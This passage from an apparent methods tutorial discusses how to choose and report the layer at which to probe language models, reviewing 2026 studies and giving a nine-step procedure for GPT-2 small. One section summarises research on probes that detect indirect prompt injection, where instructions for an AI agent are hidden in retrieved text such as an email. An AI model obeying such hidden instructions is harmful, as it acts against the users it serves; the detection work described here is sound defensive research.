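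The choice of layer can still be wrong. If a probe is 90% accurate at one layer and 89% at another, and the errors correlate at 0.8, the worse layer will score higher on a validation set of 500 examples about one time in eight. Choosing it lowers accuracy by one percentage point but doesn't bias the reported score.

When there are too few examples for three separate sets, nested cross-validation can replace them. It sets aside one fold for testing, chooses the layer by cross-validation within the remaining folds, scores that layer on the test fold, and repeats this for each fold. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will be correct. The procedure chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 of 50 splits, and chose layer 29 in another 13. The final score therefore describes the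 whole procedure and not layer 30 alone.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much the highest score in a layer sweep overstates performance. They probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for spelling properties, such as a word's last letter, at 12 evenly spaced layers. Each of the eleven tasks had about 800 examples, divided into three folds with no word in more than one fold. For each test fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two. The highest score in the sweep exceeded the score from this procedure by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

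The measured optimism is 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Picking the highest of 12 independent scores from equally good layers, each around 80% on 800 examples, would give an optimism of about 2.3 points. The measured values are lower, as one would expect when the layers share test data. The true optimism could be somewhat larger because, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the probes used to choose the layer had partly trained on the test fold. Optimism did not consistently increase with model depth.

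Overestimating a probe's score by 1 or 2 points matters little for deciding whether a concept is readable at all, but it matters a great deal when the evidence for a layer is a lead of the same size.

### Evidence from larger models

Three comparisons from 2026 give very different impressions of how much the layer matters.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found that the last layer is a poor choice. They trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words, such as how common, pleasant or concrete they are. The ten models ranged from BERT Large to Qwen3-32B. Half were encoders, which read text in both directions, and half were decoders like GPT-2. For each property, model and layer, they fitted a regression on 4,000 words with nested cross-validation, repeated ten times. The final layer never had the highest selectivity. In the decoders, under 1% of the best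 layers were in the last fifth of the model.

For the encoders, this result looks stronger by selectivity than by raw score. The best layer fell in the last fifth of the network 7% of the time by selectivity, but 30% of the time by the raw score, $R^2$, which is the share of variation that the probe explains. Selectivity subtracts the control probe's $R^2$ on shuffled labels, which was negative here, ranging from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting it therefore raises selectivity, which can favour a layer because its control probe overfits badly. For the decoders, the two measures agree.

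The shape of the curve also depended on the context in which each word appeared. Tikhomirova and Wulff fed in each word on its own, then inside the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and then in 50 natural sentences, averaging the resulting vectors. Isolated words gave sharper peaks at later layers. With context, the profiles were flatter and stayed at 80% to 90% of the peak through large parts of the network, and median selectivity rose by 0.112. Isolated words probed in GPT-2 small need a start token, because otherwise every word occupies the first position, where the model produces its few enormous values.

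Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the exact layer hardly matters. They had decided in advance to read three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters at about 0.44 of their depth, and then checked ten depths from one eighth to seven eighths. Their probes judged whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether the model could produce a correct answer to a trivia question. At one eighth of the depth, AUROC ranged from 0.650 to 0.915. From three eighths upward, it varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept. Averaged over the three concepts, the depth they had fixed in advance was within 0.004 of the best one in every model. (Steering was far more sensitive to depth.)

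Dong and colleagues found no depth that suits every model. Their probes detect indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in text the agent retrieves, such as an email. They trained a probe at each layer on eight combinations of task, attack and agent instructions, and tested it on sixteen combinations in which all three were new. The strongest layers reached an AUROC of at least 0.93, but at very different depths:

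| Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% |

Dong and colleagues advise choosing a layer for each model on a small calibration set. For the table, however, they chose the layers that scored highest on the test data. This is acceptable for describing where the peaks lie, but it somewhat inflates their best scores.

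### Why the findings can all be true

When scores are nearly flat across layers, the position of the highest one can be close to arbitrary. The last layer can score slightly lower in every comparison, and the best layer can move from one end of a plateau to the other without much change in the score. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of layer lowers the score, whereas the table above shows only which layer scores highest. Their sweep also stopped at seven eighths of the depth, so it doesn't conflict with Tikhomirova and Wulff's result for the final layer.

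AUROC itself flattens the curve when a concept is easy. Hai and Li use a standard model in which both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. If the class averages are $s$ standard deviations apart along the best direction, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 2 gives 0.921, a separation of 4 gives 0.998, and a separation of 8 gives practically 1. One layer can separate the classes twice as well as another and still appear to tie with it.

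When some examples contain no evidence of the concept, the maximum AUROC is lower, and the layers' scores cluster near that maximum too. Suppose only 30% of the examples in each class contain evidence, and the rest are neutral and score in between. Both examples contain evidence in 9% of the positive-negative pairs, and only one does in 42%. A perfect probe ranks all these pairs correctly and the other 49% at chance, so its AUROC is $0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755$ at any layer.

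The choice of concept can also flatten the curve across layers. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals and professions, in four models, using only the sign of each number in a token's vector. They defined each concept by a list of 50 tokens and read each token without context. They could find 98% to 100% of the concepts at every depth, and they conclude that no layer search is necessary. However, we would expect a flat curve for concepts defined this way, because the embedding is already enough to identify them.

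How far the test data differs from the training data probably explains the most. Sadeghi and Becker tested on new questions and reviews from the same collections. Dong and colleagues tested on new tasks, attacks and instructions, and their results for Qwen3.5-9B show how much this can change the curve. At one token near the end of the prompt, probes at nearly every layer fit the training data, where AUROC averaged 0.982 over all layers and peaked at 0.997. Far fewer layers supported a probe that transferred to the new combinations, where the average fell to 0.718, although the best layer still reached 0.926.

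The best layer also depended on the token. Across four neighbouring tokens in Qwen3.5-9B, the best layers on the new combinations were 7, 2, 14 and 7, while the best score stayed between 0.925 and 0.944. A recommendation to use layer 2 would have been wrong at the next token, where layer 14 was best.

### A procedure for GPT-2 small

A full sweep of GPT-2 small takes only thirteen small regressions, so there is little reason to skip any of them. Most of the effort should go into the data and the controls.

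1. Decide which token to read before looking at any scores. Capture the raw vectors at points 0 to 12 with one library and one set of options. Take point 12 directly from the output of block 11, before the final normalisation.

2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets by group, so that no concept word or template appears in more than one set. Keep contrasting pairs together, as Hai and Li do. The number of different words matters as much as the number of examples. When Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words and split them at random, a probe for a word's most frequent letter reached 100% at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B by memorising the words. With the same small pool and unseen test words, it got 36%, against 31% for always giving the most common answer. A pool of 6,000 words raised accuracy on unseen words to 85%.

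3. Aim for at least 500 validation and 500 test examples. Bau Lab's 80/10/10 split provides these only if there are 5,000 examples in total. With far fewer, use nested cross-validation with the same groups.

4. Collect a second validation set and a second test set of a different kind, for example natural reviews if the training sentences come from templates. They can be small, but they should resemble the text on which the probe will eventually run.

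5. Standardise the vectors at each point and fit a logistic regression. Choose the penalty by cross-validation within the training set, so that the validation set has to settle only the layer.

6. Run the same probe on the average embedding of the sentence, on randomly assigned labels, and on a copy of the model with random weights in its blocks. If no point clearly beats the embedding baseline, the sweep gives no reason to prefer a later layer.

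7. Compare each point with the best one on the same validation examples. If the best point is right and the other wrong on $b$ of $n$ examples, and the reverse happens on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b - c)/n$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b + c}/n$. With $b = 8$, $c = 5$ and $n = 500$, the lead is 0.6 points and the standard error 0.7, so the two points tie. For AUROC, resample the validation examples many times and see how much the difference varies.

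8. Among the tied points, take the one that does best on the second validation set. If that set can't separate them either, take the middle of the plateau. The earliest tied point makes sense only when computing time matters and it clearly beats the embedding baseline.

9. Score the chosen probe once on each test set, and don't change the layer afterwards.

The results should include the whole curve with its standard errors, the baselines, the list of tied points and both test scores. They should also identify the chosen point exactly, such as "the output of block 5, counting from 0". If the highest score in the sweep is included, it should be reported separately from the test score.

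It also helps to repeat the sweep with new splits and report how often each point scores best, but the repeats reuse the same examples, so they don't count as new data. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 22% to 37% of the time.
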